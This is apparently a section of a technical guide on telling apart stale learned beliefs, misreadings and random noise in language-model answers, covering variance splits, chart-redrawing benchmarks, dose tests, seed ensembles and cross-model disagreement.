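The tester also needs repeated answers to the unaltered input as a baseline, unless the temperature is zero, as it was in *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026). The tester needs to check the paraphrases too. In *Brittlebench* (2026), paraphrases written by a language model sometimes improved the results of open models, possibly because their wording was more standard.

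### Separating noise from persistent error

With several versions of the input and several samples of each, the tester can split the variance of the answers $a$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_v\left[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid v)\right]}_{\text{within a version}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_v\left(\mathbb{E}[a \mid v]\right)}_{\text{between versions}}$$

Here $v$ is the version. Suppose a model always reads a bar as 41 in one drawing of a chart, 47 in a second and 44 in a third. All the variance is between versions, and a tester who resampled only one drawing would find no spread. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to paraphrases, after converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It uses the share of variance between paraphrases to measure how sensitive a model is to wording.

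When answers are names or categories, entropy splits in the same way. The part between versions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the previous section, extended to more than two sets of answers. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked 20 factual questions in three framings each, such as offering a tip or making a threat, and drew 20 samples per framing. Where answers varied appreciably, mainly in models fine-tuned on narrow data, the spread within a framing was several times the spread between framings. Resampling one version therefore caught most of the variation, unlike with the definite but misread pictures, but a tester can't know in advance which part will be larger.

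Neither part shows whether the answers center on the right value. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides a calculation that does, although it concerns probability estimates instead of conflicts with memory. For example, a model might directly estimate how likely a claim is to be true, given reports from a news source. It might also estimate how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful or careless. Combining this second set of estimates should give the same probability as the direct estimate. The residual is the gap between the two probabilities, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

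Seven models answered some of the items in three wordings. Let $r_{ik}$ be the residual for item $i$ in wording $k$, and let it consist of a persistent part $\mu_i$ and noise that changes with each wording. With $n$ items, the estimates are

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{var}_k(r_{ik}), \qquad \widehat{\langle\mu^2\rangle} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}$$

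The first is the variance of the noise. The second is the average square of the persistent part, where $\bar r_i$ is the average of an item's three residuals. Averaging three residuals still leaves a third of the noise variance, which has to be subtracted. Otherwise, a model whose residuals merely scattered around zero would appear to have a persistent error.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, ignoring sign (0.26), and similar noise (standard deviations of 0.53 and 0.50). But the typical persistent residual was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. From these figures, leftover noise works out to about 90% of the squared average for GLM and about half for Gemini. Potash concludes that averaging several answers would mostly fix GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's. Gemini's 95% interval (0.10 to 0.40) excludes zero, so the study detects a persistent error, but it overlaps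 GLM's (0 to 0.25), so the study doesn't establish that the two models differ. Each model answered only once per wording, so the noise includes ordinary sampling randomness.

A tester can do the same calculation using the error in a numerical answer as the residual. Suppose a chart shows unemployment of 5.1%, the learned answer is 4.0%, and the tester draws the chart in three styles. One model answers 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9. Its errors average −1.1 with a variance of 0.01, so nearly all the error persists across styles. Another model answers 3.6, 6.7 and 4.7. Its errors average −0.1 with a variance of 2.5, so noise can explain all the error. A real test would average over many charts.

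An error that persists after the chart is redrawn could still be a misreading, for example if the model always reads the wrong axis on a chart with two. Using many charts helps, because a misreading is unlikely to shift the answer toward the learned value on all of them.

### Redrawing charts with new data

In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the data in the charts for 440 questions from three published collections: ChartQA (conventional charts), CharXiv (scientific figures) and ChartMuseum (which includes maps, timelines and infographics). GPT-5.2 converted each chart into data and plotting code, compared the result with the original and revised it up to five times. People reviewed the difficult cases. For each question, a program then generated ten new sets of data, drew the charts and computed the correct answers. The question stayed the same unless the new data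 made it unanswerable. Nine proprietary and six open models answered every version, seeing only one chart and the question each time.

Redrawing could itself make a chart harder to read, so the researchers also redrew each chart with its original data. On ChartMuseum, the proprietary models averaged 56.7% on the originals, 57.1% on these redrawn copies and 44.7% on the charts with new data. The open models averaged 27.5%, 26.7% and 23.5%. Reviewers audited all 142 ChartMuseum questions and found that the redrawn chart always kept the evidence needed to answer. They judged 138 questions to be as difficult as before, two easier and two harder. Five GPT models did slightly better on the redrawn copies than on the originals, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers lowered the resolution.

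To find out why models failed on the new data, Jiang and colleagues kept only the cases in which a model had answered the original chart correctly, then sorted its answers to the ten new charts. A wrong answer that repeats the answer to the original chart is a "stale prediction", and any other wrong answer is a "noisy update". These correspond to stale and scattered responses.

| Charts | Models | Correct | Stale | Scattered |
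|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3% | 14.9% | 37.8% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 15.8% | 43.2% |

Scattered responses outnumbered stale ones in every row, by more than three to one for proprietary models on ChartMuseum. Stale priors are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the failures, and misreading is a better one, especially since proprietary models were correct on 79% of the new ChartMuseum charts when the answer depended on printed text but only 46% when it depended on visual marks. For example, one question was when an index of metals prices peaked. The peak in the new chart was in December 2024, which had no label on the axis, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both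 answered November, the nearest labeled month.

Some of these failures had nothing to do with the new data. The 15 models gave 959 correct answers to original ChartMuseum charts, but in 215 of these cases (22%) the model got the question wrong when the chart was redrawn with the same data. With new data, the average failure rate was 49%. A model can answer the original correctly once by luck, so a stricter test would require it to answer both the original and its redrawn copy correctly several times.

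The stale label is also imprecise. On ChartMuseum, 22% of the proprietary models' failures and 27% of the open models' were stale. If a question has only four or five plausible wrong answers and one of them is the old answer, random misreadings would produce stale responses at about this rate. With a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer to a changed chart would be stale. On the other hand, a response is labeled stale only if its normalized wording matches the old answer, so an old answer in new words counts as scattered. And if the new data left the correct answer unchanged, a model that repeated its old answer counted as correct. A tester can reduce these problems by using questions with many possible answers and making sure the correct answer always changes.

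Jiang and colleagues looked for further signs of memory in the explanations that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before answering. They compared each model's explanation for the new chart with its explanation for the original. Another model, which did not see the final answers separately, scored how much the new explanation reused claims specific to the old chart, on a scale from 0 to 100. Stale cases averaged 86 to 89, and equally large samples of scattered cases averaged 58 to 66. In one stale case, GPT-5.4 described the two charts in nearly the same words, although the new data had changed which activity lasted longest.

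This result is consistent with the models having memorized published charts. But two explanations that lead to the same answer will naturally make similar claims, so some of the difference would appear even without any memory of the original. Claude's explanation in the same stale case also wasn't a pure copy, since it gave a later starting age for one activity and listed another that it had left out before. Every question came with a chart, so the study has no learned answers for comparison.

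The failures were fairly stable across repeated runs. Five GPT models had 321 cases in which they answered an original ChartMuseum chart correctly but got at least one of its ten new versions wrong. In 216 of these (67.3%), this happened again in both of two extra runs, though the model could fail on a different version each time. If a model misread each chart at random 20% of the time, it would make at least one error in ten charts in both extra runs about 80% of the time. The recurrence therefore shows that certain questions remain difficult, but it doesn't show that a model keeps making the same error. To detect a shared misreading or a stale prior, the tester should count how often the same chart leads to the same wrong answer.

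Jiang and colleagues warn that their labels describe models' answers but do not prove what caused them. A stale response might come from memory, chance, a harder chart, a misreading or faulty reasoning.

### Bias and variance

The distinction between constant and varying errors is an old one in statistics. A model's expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

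Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers lie from that average. Statisticians usually average over models trained with different seeds or data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead kept the model fixed and took at least 30 samples per question. On some tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving erratically. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error.

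Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among Qwen3 models, this share fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged.

Bias is not the same as a stale prior. In the earlier example of a chart showing 5.1%, a model with a weak belief and a blurred chart gave the same average answer, 4.1%, as a model with a firm belief and a clear chart. Bias accounted for most of the squared error in both cases, 92% with the blurred chart and 99.9% with the clear one.

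Whether an error counts as bias also depends on what the tester varies. Suppose a model misreads one drawing of a chart the same way in every sample but misreads other drawings of it differently. The error looks like bias if the tester only resamples answers to the first drawing, but it counts as variance if the tester also redraws the chart.

In October 2026, Graham and colleagues criticized the ratio itself. In the multiple-choice tests behind the main results on model size, each sample is one letter. The method assigns that letter nearly all the probability and then combines the samples with a geometric mean, which strongly penalizes any letter missing from many samples. The combined answer is therefore almost certain to be the most common letter. If $q_c$ is the share of samples with the correct answer and $q_m$ is the share with the most common answer, the ratio is approximately

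$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} \approx \frac{1-q_m}{1-q_c}$$

When the most common answer is correct, $q_m$ equals $q_c$ and the ratio is 1, no matter how rarely the model is wrong. The researchers illustrated this by running the original code on made-up sets of nine answers.

| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
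| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score for incoherence, above one that chooses evenly among all three answers. The score is a reasonable description of the errors, since every error departs from the model's usual answer and a vote would remove it, but it is a poor measure of how inconsistent the model is. The ratio can also rise simply because a larger model is right more often. Graham and colleagues tested three families of open models with four other measures, including entropy and the chance that two samples disagree. On the hardest fifth of one set of questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest.

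The critique seriously weakens the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions. It applies less to the finding about longer reasoning in proprietary models, which gave a probability for every option instead of a single letter.

The split into bias and variance remains useful for diagnosis, but the tester should report the two parts separately. On a conflict question, the ratio can mislead even when the most common answer is wrong. If a model names Wolf seven times and Shapiro three times, the ratio is 0.43. The ratio is the same if the seven wrong answers are instead "Shapira", a misreading of "Shapiro". If the model names Shapiro three times and seven different wrong people once each, the ratio is 1, because Shapiro is now the most common answer.

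Variance may not be an error. Graham and colleagues point out that a consistent model can give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or if the model has no preference between the options. For example, a report that someone has been elected governor but has not yet taken office could lead to two defensible answers about who the governor is.

### Varying the dose

Jiang and colleagues didn't set how far each chart's new answer lay from the old one, so they can't show whether stale responses were more common when the change was small and easy to miss, or persisted when it was large. In a dose test, the tester increases either the amount of evidence or its distance from the learned answer in steps, draws repeated samples at each step, and records their mean and spread.

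*VLM-UQBench* (2026) shows one way to control the amount of evidence in images. It applies 15 kinds of change to the image, the question or the fit between them, each at set strengths. One of them hides the part of the image that the question refers to, which could serve as the condition with no evidence. With documents, the tester could supply one, two, four or eight independent reports.

The mean alone may not distinguish the causes. Suppose a model sees several charts of the same unemployment figure and makes an independent reading error on each. The table extends the earlier example, in which the learned answer was 4.0%, the charts showed 5.1% and the model weighted memory and evidence optimally.

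| Number of charts | Mean answer in both cases | Variance with a weak belief and blurred charts | Variance with a firm belief and clear charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.083 | 0.00083 |
| 10 | 4.55% | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.083 | 0.00083 |

The mean moves toward the evidence at the same rate whether or not the charts are blurred, but the variance is always a hundred times larger when they are. In both cases the variance rises and then falls. The charts should differ in how they are drawn, to avoid a shared misreading.

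Increasing the distance between the evidence and the learned answer tests whether the model averages the two or switches between them. The table gives the most likely explanation for each of several patterns.

| What increases | Mean answer | Spread | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of a blurred image | Moves well toward the evidence | May rise before it falls | Noisy reading had limited the model |
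| Number of clear, independent reports | Moves slowly | Stays small | A firm prior |
| Distance | Covers a constant fraction of the gap | Stays the same | The model averages memory and evidence |
| Distance | Covers a constant fraction of the gap | Variance grows with the square of the gap | The model switches between memory and evidence |
| Distance | Returns to the learned answer | Shrinks | The model rejects implausible evidence |
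| Amount or distance | Stays at the learned answer | Stays near zero | Either a very firm prior or unreadable evidence |

A dose test measures how firmly a model holds its belief, which its initial answer doesn't reveal. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, meaning what it predicts now, from its weight, meaning how many new observations it is worth. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 would both put the chance of heads at 50%. If both started with no preference and the next toss is heads, their estimates become 60% and 51%.

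The researchers gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin and then added $m$ new tosses, usually 16. They varied the share of heads in the old evidence, $\pi$, and in the new tosses, $\kappa$, and fitted the model's new estimate as

$$\text{estimate} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope $a$ measures how much of the old belief remains, and $S$ measures how strongly the new tosses affect the estimate. If $a$ is 0.6 and $S$ is 0.2 after 16 new tosses, the old belief has a weight $w$ of 48 tosses. An ideal observer would give 64 old tosses a weight of 64.

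When the models received the 64 tosses one by one, the weight ranged from 20 to 53. When they received only the numbers of heads and tails, it ranged from 9 to 151. Even when both forms led to the same initial estimate, 16 new tosses moved that estimate by different amounts in five of the six locally run models. Larger models' weights were no closer to 64. But when three models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the weight ranged from 58 to 67 with either form.

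These beliefs came from the prompt, so the numbers don't show how firmly models hold beliefs from training. A tester could apply the method to stale priors by using many questions with different learned values in place of $\pi$. The form of the evidence must also stay the same at every dose, because in several models, 16 new tosses given as a count moved the estimate about twice as far as the same tosses written out. If a tester compared one detailed report with a table summarizing ten, a difference in the answers could come from the format rather than the amount of evidence.

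The order of the evidence can matter as well. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, showed small models from three families a sequence of 100 observations whose source changed halfway through. In one task, for example, a loaded die began to favor a different face. They compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian observer who gradually forgets. Before each new observation, this observer weakens its old belief $P_{\text{old}}$:

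$$P_{\text{weakened}} \propto P_{\text{old}}^{\,\gamma}$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means perfect memory. At 0.9, the observer's belief never carries more weight than about ten observations of the die. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was below 1 for every model, and instruction-tuned versions discounted older observations faster than base versions.

The gap between the models and their best-fitting observer was typically less than 13% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models update in a principled way but discount old evidence. The 13% figure has a weakness similar to the ratio's in *The Hot Mess of AI*, since the same gap is a smaller percentage when the total error is larger.

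Here the model forgets older evidence within the prompt, which is almost the reverse of relying on a stale prior. This still affects dose tests, because a model that discounts earlier reports will respond mostly to the last few. If the tester adds reports one at a time in a single conversation, the effect of the amount of evidence can't be separated from the effect of its order. The tester should start a new conversation for each dose and shuffle the reports.

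## Comparing copies trained with different random seeds

Redrawing a chart tests the same model again, but training a copy with a different seed lets us test different weights on the same evidence. If one copy always misreads "Shapiro" as "Shapira" because of a quirk in its weights, another may read the name correctly. But if one copy names Tom Wolf because most of its training text did, another will probably name him too, since it learned from the same text.

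### What a new seed changes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of such copies. It adds nine new copies of each of five small Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten per size with the originals. Every copy used the same code, settings and English documents. The seeds changed only the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and joined into training sequences. Earlier sets include MultiBERTs, which has 25 copies of the language model BERT, and an unreleased set of ten copies of Llama-2-7B.

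A deep ensemble is a group of such copies whose predictions are averaged. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They trained every network on the full dataset and found that random starting weights and shuffled data made the copies different enough to be useful. Since the copies share the same training data, they will mostly disagree about questions the data did not answer.

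### Separating doubt from disagreement

Averaging the copies' predictions mixes two things: doubt within each copy and disagreement between copies. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities that copy $m$ gives to the possible answers, and let $\bar p$ be their average over $M$ copies. The disagreement is

$$J = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

This is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed across copies instead of versions of the input. The table shows it for a question with two possible answers. Entropy is in bits, so an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1.

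| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy gives Wolf and Shapiro 50% each | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the copies are certain of Wolf, half of Shapiro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every copy is certain of Wolf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every copy is certain of Shapiro | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the copies learned from the same outdated text that Wolf is governor, and none of them accepts the report, all three numbers are zero. They are also zero if every copy reads the report and correctly names Shapiro. As with repeated samples, we can distinguish the two cases only by looking at the answers.

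Comparing copies is more useful for detecting misreadings. Suppose ten copies read a smudged report, and each copy gives the same answer in every sample. Four correctly name Shapiro, and the other six each give a different wrong name. Resampling any one copy would show no spread, but the disagreement between copies is 2.52 bits. Comparing copies will still miss some misreadings, because every copy may make the same mistake if the model's design discards the detail that matters. Copies of a vision-language model that share one pretrained image encoder will also share its errors.

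### Disputes over what the two parts mean

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a common interpretation of the formula, in which the average entropy represents uncertainty in the question or data and the disagreement represents what the model doesn't know. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues dispute both parts of this interpretation and doubt that total uncertainty is a simple sum of the two.

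The first row of the table shows one difficulty. Copies that know nothing about the governor and give each name 50% have a disagreement of zero, although ignorance is exactly what disagreement should measure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among several formal flaws and uses variance instead. If $p$ is the probability that a copy gives to one answer, then

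$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{answer}) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

where the averages run over copies and the last term is the disagreement. That term is also zero whenever all the copies make the same prediction, so the change doesn't help to detect a shared belief. For diagnosis, it is safest to treat either measure as showing only how much the copies differ.

### How much error the copies share

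Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated how much error this kind of comparison misses. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the copies, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their combined prediction and $E$ the loss of a perfect predictor. Then

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E)$$

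When copies err in different directions, combining them cancels some of the error. The researchers call the canceled error visible because it appears as disagreement between copies. The remaining error is invisible because the copies share it.

In the fitted trends, making a model ten times larger reduced disagreement by 17 to 37% and shared error by 32 to 53%, depending on the model family. Copies of larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of their remaining error. These figures are approximate because nobody can measure $E$ directly and the comparison for one family used two releases of Qwen instead of two seeds.

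Kirsch (2024) is more pessimistic in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, finding that disagreement between copies of simple image classifiers fell as the networks became wider, even though accuracy barely changed. Kirsch suggests that a wide network itself behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. Two wide networks would then give similar answers, just as the averages of two large groups are similar. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible, and the experiments did not include language models. Both studies suggest that agreement between copies of a large model is weaker evidence of a correct answer than the disagreement score alone would indicate, because some of the agreement comes from size alone.

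### What survives a change of seed

Copies with nearly the same test score can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between copies on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, two copies choose the same option about 62% of the time. These models are small and get many questions wrong, so larger ones may agree more.

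Copies agree most on what appears most often in the training text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of five PolyPythias copies at each model size. Copies of the larger models grew more alike late in training, while copies of the smallest did not. Predictions of common words and grammatical words such as "the" became similar, but predictions of rare words ended up further apart than before training. By analogy, copies should share beliefs about famous officeholders more than beliefs about obscure ones, though the study measured how often words appear, not how often facts do.

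Stereotypes are another kind of association that models learn from text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how often the ten 410-million-parameter copies found a stereotyped sentence more likely than its opposite. Overall scores on two tests had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points between copies. A stable average can hide large differences on particular topics, so a tester should compare copies question by question. Some of the variation may come from the test, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small or poorly written sets of questions explain much of the variation in their own measurements of gender bias.

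### Planting errors in the training data

None of these studies controlled the content of the training text. Krestnikov (2026) controlled it in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other, all errors on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

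Krestnikov then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. If $c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $f_i$ is the probability of wrong solution $i$, the correct solution's share is

$$\frac{c}{c + \sum_i f_i}$$

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would mislead, because a model that spreads half its probability over many wrong solutions still ranks the correct one first.

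With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in models with 86 million parameters. With the consistent false rule, it was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. The models therefore learned the false rule about as well as the truth, and had only a modest preference for the truth over random errors. The same contrast appeared on a larger set of problems in models with up to 3 billion parameters. However, the three smallest models showed no preference for the truth on the main set of problems, and the correct solution did beat one false rule of a different design, with a share of 55.6%.

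An outdated fact is more like a consistent rule than a random error, because text written during Wolf's time in office consistently describes him as governor. The outdated fact may also be more common in the training text than the new one. When 60% of Krestnikov's training data followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. These results give no reason to expect that training would filter out an outdated fact.

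The results were also stable across seeds. Most of the main experiments used four seeds, and the standard deviation of the overall score was under one point for the 86-million-parameter models. This supports the idea that copies share consistent errors but does not test it directly, because Krestnikov did not report whether different copies got the same problems wrong.

### When copies share a prior but not an outcome

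Copies with the same learned belief may still respond differently to evidence against it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game in which they knew both the prior and the ideal response. A key normally opens a locked chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. If the lock changes with probability $\nu$, then after $k$ failed attempts with the key, the probability that it has changed is

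$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu$ at 5%, this rises to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a simulated player who switched tools with these probabilities. The models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, so they had learned almost exactly the prior the researchers put into the data.

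The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for winning. They also made early switching rarer in the original games, so that the models started with a habit of persisting with the key. Of 210 training runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. In one setting, three of ten runs learned to switch. If each of those ten copies either always or never switched, the disagreement between them would be 0.88 bits.

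The models could hardly have misread the evidence, because a failed attempt always produced the single word "nothing". So an old habit can make copies disagree if only some of them learn to abandon it. However, each of the ten original models also had its own set of generated games, so the models differed in more than their seeds. The models were also tiny, and the conflict concerned actions instead of facts.

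### A seed test for knowledge conflicts

No published study appears to have varied the pretraining seed in a knowledge-conflict test on ordinary language models. Fouilhé and colleagues varied the model family, size, further training and prompt, but not the seed. The public PolyPythia copies are also poorly suited to such a test. The standard 160-million-parameter Pythia answered only 13% of factual questions correctly even without a contradiction in the prompt, so it has few learned answers to test. Even for capitals and official languages, the researchers report reliable recall only in models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the largest PolyPythias.

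A developer with larger copies could run the test by asking each one the question with and without the report. The table gives some possible results for ten copies that all name Wolf without the report. For simplicity, each copy gives the same answer in every sample.

| Answers with the report | Disagreement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf 10 | 0 | A shared stale prior, or a report that no copy can read |
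| Wolf 7, Shapiro 3 | 0.88 bits | A shared belief that some copies abandon, or a partly legible report |
| Shapiro 4, six wrong names once each | 2.52 bits | Misreadings that depend on the weights |
| Shapira 10 | 0 | A misreading caused by the document, the training data or the model's design |

These explanations are predictions from the definitions and the studies above, and nobody has confirmed them on copies of a large model.

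### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Training and running ten copies takes about ten times as much compute as one. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that five copies already improve predictions considerably and that more than ten add little. Diagnosis may need more copies, because if one training run in five would lead to a different answer, five copies will still all agree 33% of the time, and ten copies 11%.

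It takes less compute to start from one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts it to a task. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with three seeds for each of two models and measured 32 human-like biases in judgment, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed. Changing the seed had a small effect on the biases and a slightly smaller one on factual knowledge. When they swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, the overall pattern of biases still depended more on the pretrained model than on the data. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining in place, including any stale beliefs.

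Adapter ensembles are cheaper still. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights $W^*$ and trains only a small correction made from two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W^* + \alpha BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) explains that this requires training far fewer parameters. But every copy keeps the same $W^*$, which holds both the learned beliefs and most of the model's ability to read. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies disagree less when they share more of their training before separating, and copies made with adapters share all of their pretraining.

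Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested whether disagreement between adapters reveals gaps in a model's knowledge. They trained five adapters with different seeds for Llama 3 8B and five for Gemma 3 27B, then took one answer from each adapter to trivia questions without documents. Disagreement detected wrong answers no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.499 for Llama and 0.498 for Gemma. The spread of five ordinary samples from one model did better, at 0.731 and 0.636. Five answers give only a coarse measure, but this limit applied equally to both methods. A tester who can't repeat pretraining would learn more from resampling answers and altering the input, or from comparing existing models trained on different data.

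## Comparing models trained on different data or to different dates

Models from different developers or different years learn from different text, so they can hold different beliefs, whereas copies trained with different seeds learn from the same text. If only one of several models has learned that Tom Wolf governs Pennsylvania, it may name Wolf in every sample while the others name Josh Shapiro. Resampling that model would not reveal the error, because it would keep giving the same answer, but comparing it with the other models would show that its belief is unusual.

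### Scoring disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a score for this situation. The tester samples answers from the model under test and from several comparison models, then rates how close any two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Let $W$ be the average similarity between two answers from the tested model, and $B$ the average similarity between one of its answers and one from another model. The score is

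$$\text{gap} = W - B$$

The gap is large when a model's answers agree with each other but not with the other models' answers. Adding the model's own spread, $1-W$, to the gap gives a total score of $1-B$. The table shows some possible results after every model has seen the report on the new governor. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same name and 0 otherwise.

| Tested model | Comparison models | $W$ | $B$ | Gap |
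|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Wolf | Always Shapiro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Shapira | Always Shapiro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Shapiro | Always Wolf | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Wolf | Always Wolf | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half Wolf, half Shapiro | Always Shapiro | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gap is the same whether the tested model has an outdated belief, has misread the name, or is the only model to answer correctly. It is zero when every model shares the outdated belief. It can also be zero when the tested model is undecided, so the gap is most informative for a model that always gives the same answer.

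Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and on ten tasks that included trivia, translation, summarization and arithmetic. They compared the total score, computed from two answers per model, with the spread of ten answers from one model. On average across models, the total score separated wrong answers from right ones better on every task. Its AUROC was 0.15 higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.13 higher on German-to-English translation. On a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

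The gap was most useful when a model's own answers varied little, which is where self-consistency is least useful. Among the 5% of cases with the least variation, the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. It worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, because they then agreed on right answers but gave different wrong ones. It worked poorly for summarization, since two good summaries can differ a great deal. The researchers warn that models with similar training data may agree on an error, which would make the gap too small. None of the ten tasks gave a model evidence that conflicted with its memory, so the results show that the gap can find confident errors but not what caused them.

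Models can also disagree when none of them has misread the text or relied on a stale prior. In Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), *Same Text, Different Numbers*, seven models from different developers scored 1,946 company earnings calls on qualities such as sentiment and political risk. When managers on one call discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model cited the discussion and gave a political-risk score of 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned it and gave a score of zero. Both had read the passage, but they applied different ideas of what counts as political risk. Across all the measures, only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. A tester can largely avoid this problem by asking questions with one checkable answer, such as who holds an office.

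### How independent the models are

Comparing models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used 349 models from a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with more than 12,000 questions on each. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random.

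Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Suppose one of three wrong options is tempting and attracts 70% of errors, while the other two attract 15% each. Two models that choose independently in these proportions will agree 54% of the time, not far below the Helm average. But the option could be tempting because the models share a misconception or because the question is confusingly worded, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate.

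Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company. According to their fitted trend, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 14 percentage points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on HuggingFace. A tester who compares the best available models may therefore get less independence than expected.

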